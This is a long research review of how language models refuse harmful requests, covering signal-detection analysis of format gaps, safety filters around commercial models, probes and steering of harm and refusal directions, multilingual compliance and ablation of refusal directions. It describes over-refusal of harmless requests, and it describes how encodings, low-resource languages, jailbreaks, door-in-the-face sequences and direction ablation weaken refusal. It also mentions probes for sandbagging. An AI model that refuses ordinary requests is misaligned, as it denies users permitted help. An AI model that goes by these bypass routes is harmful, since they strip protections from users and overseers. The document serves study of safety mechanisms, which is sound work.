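A model may refuse less in one format because it is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones there, or because it demands a stronger harm signal before it refuses. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Assume that the harm signals of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of harmful requests follow the same curve around a higher mean. The distance between the two means is the sensitivity, d′. The model refuses whenever the signal is above the refusal threshold, t. If H is the share of harmful requests it refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

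d′ = z(H) − z(F)

t = −z(F)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. The following figures are invented:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format 1 | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| Format 2 | 61% | 1% | 2.61 | 2.33 |
| Format 3 | 61% | 10% | 1.56 | 1.28 |

The format gap between formats 1 and 2 is 29 points. The model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests almost equally well in both, but its threshold for refusing is higher in format 2. In format 3, the threshold is the same as in format 1, but the model is worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. Someone who tested only harmful requests could not tell formats 2 and 3 apart, although they need different repairs. Lowering the threshold would restore the lost refusals in either format, but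 it would make the model refuse many more harmless requests in format 3 and only modestly more in format 2.

The calculation becomes unreliable when refusals are very rare or nearly universal. If the model had refused three of 100 harmless requests in format 2 instead of one, d′ would have been 2.16.

Applied to the refusal rates in the encoding study, the formulas give these results:

| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | d′ | Encoded: harmful / harmless refused | d′ |
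|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | 2.69 | 99% / 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | 2.63 | 91% / 30% | 1.87 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | 2.64 | 93% / 48% | 1.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | 2.02 | 91% / 63% | 1.01 |

The threshold fell in all four models, and sensitivity probably fell too in Qwen, Tülu and Mistral. For example, if only Tülu's threshold had moved, it would have refused more than 99% of the encoded harmful requests instead of 93%. Each of these three falls in d′ is two to three times its standard error, so the evidence is moderate, and it depends on the assumption about bell curves. Llama's d′ of zero is much less informative than it looks, because a model with a low enough threshold refuses practically everything, however well it can tell the requests apart. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the encoding makes the models treat harmful and harmless requests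 alike or just pushes refusal rates for both toward 100%.

Attaching a blank image seems mainly to lower the refusal threshold. GPT-4o mini refused 12% of harmless sensitive questions without the image and 46% with it, while its compliance with comparable harmful questions fell from 6% to 1%. If noncompliance with a harmful question counts as refusal, d′ falls only from 2.73 to 2.43, while the threshold t falls from 1.17 to 0.10.

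A lower d′ could mean that the model no longer registers the harm, or that it registers the harm but fails to use it. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which was true for encoded requests by training a probe on plain requests and testing it on encoded versions of the same ones. The probe scored almost perfectly, but they withdrew the result because it could have done so by recognizing individual requests, without detecting harm. On encoded versions of requests it had not seen in training, its score dropped to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, which was lower than its score on new requests in plain text. This hints that the harm signal was weaker in the encoded versions, though the researchers do not claim so.

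### Opposite failures in two models

In the multiple-choice study, whenever a model's compliance differed between formats, it was higher for forced choice than for open questions, so the study shows at most single dissociations.

The results contain a reversed association between compliance in the two formats. DeepSeek-V3.2 complied less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro with open questions (1.3% against 7.7%) but far more often in forced choice (96.7% against 21.3%). Mistral-7B complied more often than Gemini in both, so no single rising or falling curve can pass through all three models. The reversal between DeepSeek and Gemini also appears in Chinese, so it is unlikely to be noise. A multiple-choice threshold that differs between models would be enough to explain this pattern.

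Tests with image attachments come closer to showing opposite failures. Adding a blank image reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance with harmful requests from 18% to zero, but raised compliance from 48% to 81% in Pixtral-12B, a downloadable model. However, Claude complied less than Pixtral both with and without the image, so a resource artifact could explain the pattern.

Gringras found a similar pattern for sycophancy under a scaffold that breaks each question into parts. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% in Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% in Llama 4. Opus again resisted more often than Llama 4 in both conditions, but by only 2.4 percentage points under the scaffold.

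Only one pair of results among these studies looks like a full double dissociation of refusal, and in that pair Mistral-7B refused the encoded requests because it could not read them. Zhang and colleagues tested a second encoding, in which Llama-3.1-8B refused 59% of harmful requests, compared with 92% in plain text. Mistral refused 100% in the encoding and 38% in plain text. Each model refused many more harmful requests than the other in one format, so a resource artifact cannot explain the difference. But Mistral also refused all the harmless encoded requests, and it could not restate any of the encoded requests in plain language when asked. Llama could read the encoding, and it refused fewer of the harmless requests (41%) than of the harmful ones.

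None of these five studies shows two models with opposite failures of refusal that remain after checking comprehension and responses to harmless requests. Such a pair may still be found, because researchers have mostly looked for formats that weaken refusal rather than models that refuse better in the unusual format. Even if one is found, the two models might never have had the same safety system.

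### What refusal rates can exclude

Testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones can provide evidence against a pure shift in the refusal threshold. Such a shift leaves sensitivity (d′) unchanged, so it cannot by itself explain why sensitivity was lower for encoded requests in Qwen, Tülu and Mistral. The encoding must also have weakened the harm signal or made it noisier.

Equal sensitivity in two formats is evidence against a weaker detector in one of them, but the model could still have separate detectors that are equally good. Lower sensitivity in one format does not establish that there are two detectors either, because a single detector may receive poorer input in that format, for example if the model has trouble reading the text.

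Refusal rates cannot distinguish between separate routes, a shifted threshold and competition, although results from the fifth multiple-choice option provide some evidence for competition in several models.

In the image study, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a filter outside the model was causing the extra refusals. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own servers without a filter, and a blank image still raised refusals of harmless sensitive questions by 28 to 32 points in three separate tests. They also ran Gemma-3-12B both on their own servers and through Amazon's commercial service. Refusal rates differed by no more than 3 points between the two, and the image raised them by 7 points in both. For these two models, the effect comes from the weights. For Claude, GPT-4o mini and the other models that the researchers could reach only through a company's service, a filter could still be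 responsible for part of the gap.

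## Refusals made by filters outside the model

Users of a commercial AI service can't easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) distinguishes three layers at which a refusal can occur. An input filter checks the request and can block it before or during the model's reply. If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. If the model answers instead, an output filter may withhold the answer.

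A company can switch off a filter or retrain the model, and neither change affects the other component. A double dissociation in the combined system's refusals could therefore reveal two real mechanisms without being evidence of a division inside the model.

Refusals at the three layers also support different conclusions about the model. A written refusal shows that the model refused. A block by an output filter usually means that the model didn't refuse, since the filter had an answer to withhold. A block by an input filter doesn't show what the model would have done.

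### What the filters read

Meta's Llama Guard 3 is itself a language model, and developers can use it to check requests, replies or both. Such a filter learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy, like a chat model's refusals, may depend on how well those examples represent each format. The format also changes the text the filter reads. An input filter has more harmful text to detect when a multiple-choice question includes harmful options, and an output filter judges quite different text when the reply is a command for other software than when it is a paragraph of advice. Any of these differences could produce a format gap, in either direction, even if the model behaves identically in both formats.

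Developers also change how the model itself declines. In August 2025, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduced a method for training GPT-5 to reply as helpfully as safety allows, rather than mainly to refuse. The method is meant especially for dual-use questions, which could have a harmless or harmful purpose. A model trained this way may give a limited answer where an older one would have declined.

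Limited answers, in which a model hedges but still helps, are common. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and Jovanović, 2026) tested frontier models on biological research prompts and found that nine of 18 often answered dual-use requests this way. A filter that can only pass or block text can't write such replies, so they probably come from the model itself. As models give more limited answers, filters may account for a growing share of outright refusals.

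### Counting the layers separately

Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models in August 2026. The test sets label 5,914 of the prompts as harmless, 1,149 as controversial and 601 as harmful, though many of the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Jordan identified the filters' decisions from the status code or stated reason that a company's programming interface can return when it blocks a request. Jordan counted a reply as a written refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it as one.

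| Model | Blocked by a filter | Refused in writing | Filters' share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 794 | 790 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 146 | 1,029 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash combined | 60 | 2,272 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 1,990 | Less than 0.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 1,599 | 0% |

Opus 5 wrote the fewest refusals of the six models. With the blocks included, its total of 1,584 is the third highest and almost equal to GPT-5 mini's. Models from the same company can have different shares, as Anthropic's Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 do. Jordan identified only four blocks by output filters, three for Gemini 3.1 Pro and one for Haiku.

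The filter around Opus 5 and the model itself stopped harmful and harmless prompts at different rates. The filter stopped 9% of the harmless prompts and about 22% of the harmful ones. Opus 5 refused about 73% of the harmful prompts, but this understates how reliably it refused, because the filter had already removed some of them. The model refused about 94% of the harmful prompts that the filter let through, along with about 6% of the harmless ones.

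On HarmBench, one of the sets of harmful requests, Opus 5 refused 59.7% of requests in writing and Haiku refused 98.4%. Counting only written refusals gives a difference of 39 points between the models. The filter blocked another 34.6% of the requests to Opus 5, so a user would have seen a difference of only about 4 points. Without the filter, Opus 5's refusal rate could be anywhere from 59.7%, if the model would have answered every blocked request, to 94.3%, if it would have refused them all.

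The filter's share of refusals also depends on the requests. The filter made 74% of the refusals that Opus 5's users would have seen on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, but 17% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts. A share measured on one set of requests or in one format may not hold for another.

### Refusals that depend on the conversation

Jordan separated the layers to study whether the door-in-the-face technique affects the model's own refusals. In this technique, known from experiments on people, someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one, which the other person is now more likely to grant. The main experiment tested nine models with 60 requests for a negative opinion about a kind of institution, such as airlines. These requests are not dangerous, but models often decline them.

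Having just refused the larger request had opposite effects on different models:

| Model | Answered when asked directly | Answered after refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.6 sol answered more often than Opus 5 when asked directly but less often after a refusal, and Gemini answered less often than both in each condition. This is a reversed association, but a refusal threshold that shifts by different amounts in different models after an earlier refusal would be enough to produce it. Jordan also chose questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. This probably lowered how often Opus 5 answered when asked directly, and may have contributed to the reversal between it and GPT-5.6 sol.

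However, no model became significantly more likely to answer the refused requests from the public test sets. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code.

Jordan argues that only the model's own layer can respond to earlier turns in a conversation, which is true if the filter reads each request alone. A filter that reads the whole conversation could also respond to them. Status codes are therefore better evidence of which layer refused than sensitivity to context is.

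### Clues to the source of a refusal

The wording of a refusal does not reliably show its source. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, an assessment of how models handle political criticism, found that some refusals were very short and gave no explanation, while others cited legal, policy or safety reasons. Keyword scoring, which was unreliable in Gringras's study, also misjudged whether some replies in Jordan's tests were refusals. A check for phrases that typically open refusals put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often began with such a phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the check gave 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because its refusals opened more conversationally.

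Consistent refusals don't show that a filter is responsible either. Jordan took harmless and controversial prompts that a model had refused in writing and re-sent each one four times. Under the main counting rule, only 2% to 15% of the prompts, depending on the model, drew a mixture of refusals and answers. Looser rules gave higher figures, but a model's own refusals can evidently be quite stable.

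*RefusalBench* found that refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models, and that the odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for models reached through Anthropic's interface. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to the access path, meaning everything between the user and the model's reply, and not to the weights. Their main evidence is that 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals received the same reason code, "safety policy", which they take as a sign of a few standard refusal templates. But a model can also learn a standard refusal in training, so a shared reason code does not establish which component refused. The estimate of 21 is also imprecise. The plausible range is about 6 to 78 when the analysis accounts for the similarity of responses from the same model.

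How one interprets a change in refusals between model versions depends on whether the refusals come from the model or a filter. Weidener and colleagues also report Youden's J, which for refusal is the share of requests refused that should be, minus the share refused that should not be. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use requests. New training could have caused the drop, but so could a new or stricter filter around a model that tells these two kinds of request apart as well as before.

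An empty reply can also have more than one cause. Jordan found that the safety filter on Gemini models, which also served as judges, sometimes returned an empty reply without an error. GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5 mini could also return no visible text because their hidden reasoning had used up the permitted length. A researcher who counts every empty reply as a refusal could mistake a length limit for a safety mechanism, especially if one format requires more reasoning than another.

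### Comparing closed and open models

The same difficulty arises when researchers compare commercial services with models that anyone can download. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index combines five evaluations and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. To imitate what a motivated person could do, the company tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open models locally without safety classifiers.

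This is a sensible choice for estimating what such a person could obtain. But a closed model's score includes the effect of any filters its developer runs, while an open model's score reflects the model alone. A closed model could therefore score higher without having learned to refuse any better. It could also score lower if its filter blocked many harmless requests. The first version of the index leaves malicious tool calls for later, so it can't yet be used to tell whether the model or the filter treats them differently from prose.

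### Assigning a format gap to the model

Even a count of each layer's refusals may not settle whether a format gap comes from the model. Let b be the share of harmful requests that an input filter blocks in some format, and m the share that the model refuses in writing. Without the filter, the model would refuse some share q, which must satisfy

m ≤ q ≤ m + b

assuming that the filter doesn't affect how the model treats the requests it lets through. Blocks by an output filter don't belong in b if the model had already answered. For two formats, the difference in the model's own refusal rates then lies within these limits:

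m₁ − (m₂ + b₂) ≤ q₁ − q₂ ≤ (m₁ + b₁) − m₂

Some invented figures show how wide the limits can be:

| | Prose | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the input filter | 30% | 5% |
| Refused in writing | 60% | 60% |
| All refusals | 90% | 65% |
| Possible refusal rate without the filter | 60–90% | 60–65% |

A user would see a 25-point gap between the formats. The model's own gap could be as large as 30 points in the same direction or 5 points in the opposite one. The model may treat the formats differently even though its rates of written refusal are equal, because the filter removed six times as many requests in prose. In a closed system without status codes, a researcher would know only the totals of 90% and 65%, and would have even less basis for attributing the gap to the model.

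Status codes narrow the range most when the filter blocks few requests. They would leave almost no uncertainty for GPT-5 mini, which had no blocks in Jordan's tests, but they leave a range of about 35 points for Opus 5 on HarmBench. Using status codes this way assumes that the company reports every block.

Testing the same model with its filters off removes the uncertainty about b. Only the developer of a closed model can turn its filters off, but some have done so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside evaluators, in tests before a model's release, had access both with the normal filters in place and with safety filters disabled. Running the same requests in both formats, with the filters on and off, would separate the model's format gap from the filter's contribution. That contribution may be small even when a filter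 blocks many requests, because a block changes the outcome only for requests the model would otherwise have answered.

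## Probing: whether the model registers harm when it fails to refuse

A model that answers a harmful request may have no internal signal that the request is harmful, or it may have a clear signal that doesn't lead to a refusal. The refusal rate would be the same in both cases, but developers would need to improve detection in the first and the step from detection to refusal in the second.

### Harm and refusal at different points in the prompt

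Researchers usually measure refusal at the end of the prompt, just before the model's first word. Chat software ends the prompt with a few tokens, added after the user's text, that mark where the reply should begin. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last of these added tokens with the last token of the user's text. The model has received the whole request by either point.

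When a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, harm and refusal occur together, so its activations could reflect either. They occur separately when the model makes a mistake, by answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations for each kind of mistake with those for correct refusals and correct answers in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

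| Mistake | End of the user's text | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | Closer to harmful requests it refused | Closer to harmless requests it answered |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Closer to harmless requests it answered | Closer to harmful requests it refused |

The earlier position therefore reflects whether the request is harmful, and the later one reflects what the model is about to do. Alternatively, the later position may also represent harm, and the model may make these mistakes because it has misjudged the requests.

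To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is the direction and α sets the strength. They took a harm direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Registering harm favors "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse favors "No".

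| Steering | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Toward the opposite judgment along the harm direction | Certainly | No |
| Toward refusal along the refusal direction | No | No |

Steering along the harm direction reversed the model's judgment. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Steering along it changed the answer for harmful requests to "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction promotes words of refusal, which is more plausible than that it made the requests seem safe. But if they are right, the "No" for harmless requests doesn't show that the model's judgment stayed the same.

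The steering result has held up only in part. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that a harm direction reversed 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it first appeared to reverse 23%, but reversed none in a stricter test against random directions of the same size.

Zhao and colleagues found that the two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Gupta and colleagues had found similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 in other models. Where and how researchers extract the directions may account for much of this disagreement. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a similarity of 0.98 when both directions came from the end of the user's text and from overlapping sets of examples, but only 0.16 when the refusal direction came from later in the process.

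Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal can remain when refusal fails. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also barely changed the harm signal. On harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, a classifier built on Qwen2's own harm signal was 75% accurate, while Llama Guard 3 was 17.8% accurate. *HARC* (2026), however, found that jailbreaks can suppress either signal before the reply begins, and introduced a training method that ties the two together.

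### Two stages, not two safety mechanisms

These results fit a sequence in which the model first registers harm and a later stage determines whether it refuses. The harm signal appears at an earlier token, and changing it affects both the model's judgment and its refusals. Two parallel safety mechanisms could each produce a refusal without the other, but detecting harm prevents nothing unless a later stage acts on it. On this reading, the two stages form one safety mechanism, even though they can fail separately.

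The two kinds of mistake resemble a double dissociation, since one shows harm detection without refusal and the other shows refusal without harm detection. They separate these two operations, as in Chater and Ganis's circuit, rather than refusal in one format from refusal in another.

Models sometimes refuse requests when the harm signal is low, so something else can also trigger refusal, and the sequence is probably not a strict chain. The steering also doesn't show that harm affects refusal only through the refusal direction. A direct test would add the harm direction while ablating the refusal direction. If the model still refused, harm would also affect refusal in some other way.

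The two stages also seem to develop at different times in training. The nonprofit Ai2 publishes intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so researchers can track how a direction forms. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions for moral content were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, when the model learns only to predict text. Instruction tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them nearly unchanged. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor, whose cosine similarity to the final version was 0.155. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar pattern for harm. Directions from late in pretraining could already steer the finished chat model modestly, but those from after instruction tuning were much more effective.

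### Which information refusal uses

A model may contain a lot of information about why a request is wrong without that information affecting whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by comparing refusal with moral judgment, which is whether the model labels something right or wrong.

The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. An illustrative pair asks for help embezzling from an employer and for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the model's processing of the other and measured how far the refusal signal moved. Repeating this with only k directions that carry moral content gives

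R(k) = (effect of copying k directions) / (effect of copying everything)

As k increased from 1 to 3, 8 and 16, R for moral judgment rose from 0.05 to 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66. R for refusal rose from 0.03 to 0.27 and then stayed roughly flat, at 0.22 and 0.24. Copying the harm direction alone gave 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo uses the harm signal but not most of the moral content that the model uses for judgment.

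This evidence is only suggestive. The statistical interval for the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero, and determining whether the gap is real would take about 140 pairs. The harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, so most of what moves the refusal signal in these pairs is still unidentified. The experiment also measured an internal signal rather than actual refusals, and the model refused at most 17% of requests in a related test, even at the most harmful levels.

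The same measurements gave different results in two other model families:

| Model | Refusal, 16 moral directions | Moral judgment, 16 moral directions | Refusal, harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Refusal in Llama seems to use moral content as broadly as judgment does. Qwen's gap between refusal and judgment falls between Llama's and OLMo's, but with only 19 pairs it could be zero. The contrast between OLMo and Llama is partly due to measuring them at different layers, Llama at layer 12 and OLMo at layer 16. At layer 12, OLMo's values are 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a much smaller gap than at layer 16.

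The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. During that reasoning, its refusal direction was more similar to the harm direction (0.49) than to the rest of the moral content (0.13), but this is only a correlation. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the copying test on this model because the test requires a direction that can change whether the model refuses, and no single direction removed refusal while leaving the model coherent. Ablating a direction from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals on new requests, and ablating one from the end of the reasoning reversed none. Ablating a third, averaged over the reasoning, removed refusal in 88% of cases but made the output incoherent. One possible reason is that the decision isn't yet fixed at the end of the prompt. In small tests, changing the reasoning could switch the model from refusing to complying or the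 reverse.

If refusal depends on a narrow harm signal, a request's format could weaken that signal and make the model less likely to refuse, even though the model would still call the request wrong if asked. This is more likely in a model like OLMo than in one like Llama, so the reason refusal rates differ between formats in one model may not apply to another.

### Languages as a test case

Translation changes the form of a request while keeping its content roughly fixed, and researchers have compared many more languages than formats. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave models 572 harmful requests in English and 13 other languages. These are the compliance rates for three models in four of the languages:

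| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Interventions using a refusal direction from one language also affect refusal in others, so the languages appear to share much of the later stage of refusal. The rates alone might instead suggest separate mechanisms for English and Yoruba. Ablating a direction derived only from English prompts raised compliance in every language. Ablating directions from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects across languages, with compliance usually near or above 90%. Adding the English direction lowered compliance. In Gemma, compliance fell to zero for most languages and from 58% to 28% for Yoruba.

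Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to poorer separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. On a measure where 1 means tight, distinct clusters and 0 means overlapping ones, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But it scored 0.32 in Yoruba, where it complied with harmful requests far more often than in German, so poor separation can't fully explain the gaps. The position of the clusters also matters. The harmful requests the models answered lay between the harmful and harmless clusters, and moving them toward the refused requests made the models refuse nearly all of them.

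A model can separate two kinds of request perfectly and still fail to refuse. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses when its harm signal is above 3.

| | Signal for harmless requests | Signal for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 |
| Second language | −2 | 2 |

The model refuses harmful requests only in English, but the signal is 4 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones in both languages. A probe trained on the second language would therefore learn a cutoff near 0 and classify every request correctly.

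*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports failures of this kind. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by available training data. Each of 385 harmful requests was paired with a harmless one of similar structure. Under ordinary translation, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from about 8% in the top tier to more than 70% in the bottom two. Probes trained separately for each language scored at least 0.85 in the top three tiers. In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), the probes could still detect harm even where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu (in the lowest tier), the probes approached chance in late layers, which suggests that the harm signal itself was disappearing.

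Ifebi and colleagues found that both the harm signal and the refusal signal were weakened in most failures. They found no case in which an adequate harm signal reached the refusal stage and something then suppressed refusal. If this is right, strengthening the refusal stage might help in Hindi, but in Yoruba harm detection would have to improve first.

This account has some weaknesses. The researchers applied a fixed threshold of 0.95 to all languages, so they assumed, rather than showed, that the threshold doesn't vary between them. They also counted every coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, which would include irrelevant answers to requests the model had misunderstood. A simple two-stage account also doesn't predict that, across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal in Llama and Aya (correlations of −0.68 and −0.79), though the correlation was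 positive in Qwen.

Tool calls resemble the better-resourced languages in that harm stays readable. Rodríguez and colleagues found this across conversation and tool use, although the directions for harm were not identical between the two.

### The limits of probes

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found an example in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model without attention heads. A probe on one component could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, even when the two were so similar that a classifier using only surface features scored 0.54, close to chance. But that component did not control refusal. Probes there also detected harm in five base models, with scores of 0.89 to 0.99. Base models haven't had refusal training, so a probe's success doesn't show that a model has a working safety mechanism.

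A probe can also score well without detecting harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models and got accuracies above 98% on new examples from the same datasets, but accuracy often collapsed on other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly labelled only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Its harmful training examples were questions and its harmless ones were instructions, so it may have learned partly to tell questions from instructions.

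Wang, Wei and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama probes still labelled about four-fifths of these sentences as harmful. After the researchers reworded the harmless sentences, accuracy recovered to 96–98%. Harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, also caused false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

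The models may have had a harm signal despite these failures. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples most easily, which may have been wording rather than harm. The main experiments also used the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that activations reflect refusal more than harm. Accuracy can also collapse without any loss of information. In the invented example above, a probe that kept its English cutoff of 3 would label every harmful request in the second language as harmless, even though it ranked all of them above the harmless ones. Comparisons between formats should therefore report both a probe's accuracy at a fixed cutoff and how well it ranks requests.

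A probe can learn to detect the format of a prompt instead of the property it is meant to detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Tests usually have a distinctive structure, so the study used four sets of prompts to partly separate format from purpose. The probes responded mainly to the test-like structure and failed on free-form prompts. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found a related problem in probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Removing text that gave the behavior away lowered the probes' scores by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale. Neither study tested probes for harm, but those could also learn format if most of the harmful examples are in prose and most of the harmless ones are not.

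A fair test of transfer would include harmful and harmless requests in every format and train the probe on one format at a time. All versions of a request would go in the same set, either training or test, so that the probe can't succeed by recognizing requests it was trained on. The probe that Zhang and colleagues withdrew may have done this. The test should also include a classifier that uses only the surface text. If that classifier transfers from prose to tool calls as well as the probe does, the probe's success is weak evidence that the two formats share a harm signal.

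Even when a probe passes, an intervention is needed to show that refusal depends on the information the probe detects, and it must be made at an early enough layer. When Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from a harmless request into Llama-3.1-8B's processing of a similar harmful one, the refusal signal fell consistently at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16. By layer 16, refusal seems to be largely determined. An experimenter who tried only that layer might wrongly conclude that harm did not affect the refusal.

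## Ablation: whether refusal rests on one internal component or several

Ablation can test whether refusal depends on the information that a probe finds. An experimenter can control the size and location of the damage and give the model the same requests before and after, whereas neuropsychologists usually have no test scores from before a patient's injury.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compared an intact model with one missing the weights of interest and, as a control, one missing randomly chosen weights. It also spread the lesion across the layers so that damage to a single critical layer could not explain the result.

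Ablation still shares other problems with patient studies, including resource artifacts. It can also put a model into states it wouldn't normally enter, so Roll and colleagues treat ablation as a stress test and don't infer from it what a part normally does.

Different symptoms can come from damage to many of the same parts. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), some lesions made models answer like people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting, and others like people with Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but makes little sense. With a few exceptions, the lesions for the two disorders shared many attention heads.

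Intact parts of a model may also compensate for an ablated component. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay inactive until an experimenter suppresses features earlier in the network.

### A single direction in 13 models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, depended on a single direction. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablating the direction sharply reduced those refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

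However, several components can write to a single direction, because any attention head or neuron can add to the residual stream along it. Suppose a model had one detector for harmful prose and another for harmful tool calls, and both wrote to this direction. Ablating it would stop refusals in both formats, even though the detectors were separate. Finding a single direction is therefore evidence against routes that stay separate all the way to refusal, but not against separate detectors.

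Removing the direction did not always end refusal. After ablation, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. Qwen 7B, whose default system prompt is minimal, complied with 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it. Arditi and colleagues suspect that this difference comes partly from how the two model families respond to system prompts in general, and not only from what the prompts contain. Either way, something in Llama-2 could still produce refusals without the direction, and GPT-OSS-20B seems to have no such direction that can be cleanly removed.

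### Many directions, and why right angles are not enough

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by their effects instead of taking the difference between two averages. To qualify, a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely as they added more of it. Ablating it also had to make the model answer harmful requests it had refused, while leaving its replies to harmless ones unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, they found whole regions of directions that qualified. Each region is a cone, made up of every direction of the form

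r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and the λ's are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. Even a cone with two b's contains infinitely many directions, so counting refusal directions can't reveal how many mechanisms a model has.

It might seem that directions at right angles must at least be independent under intervention. Within a single layer this is true. An invented example shows how it can fail one layer later. Suppose the residual stream contains an amount u = 3 along one direction and v = 1 along another at a right angle to it. The next layer reads u and adds twice its value to v:

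v′ = v + 2u

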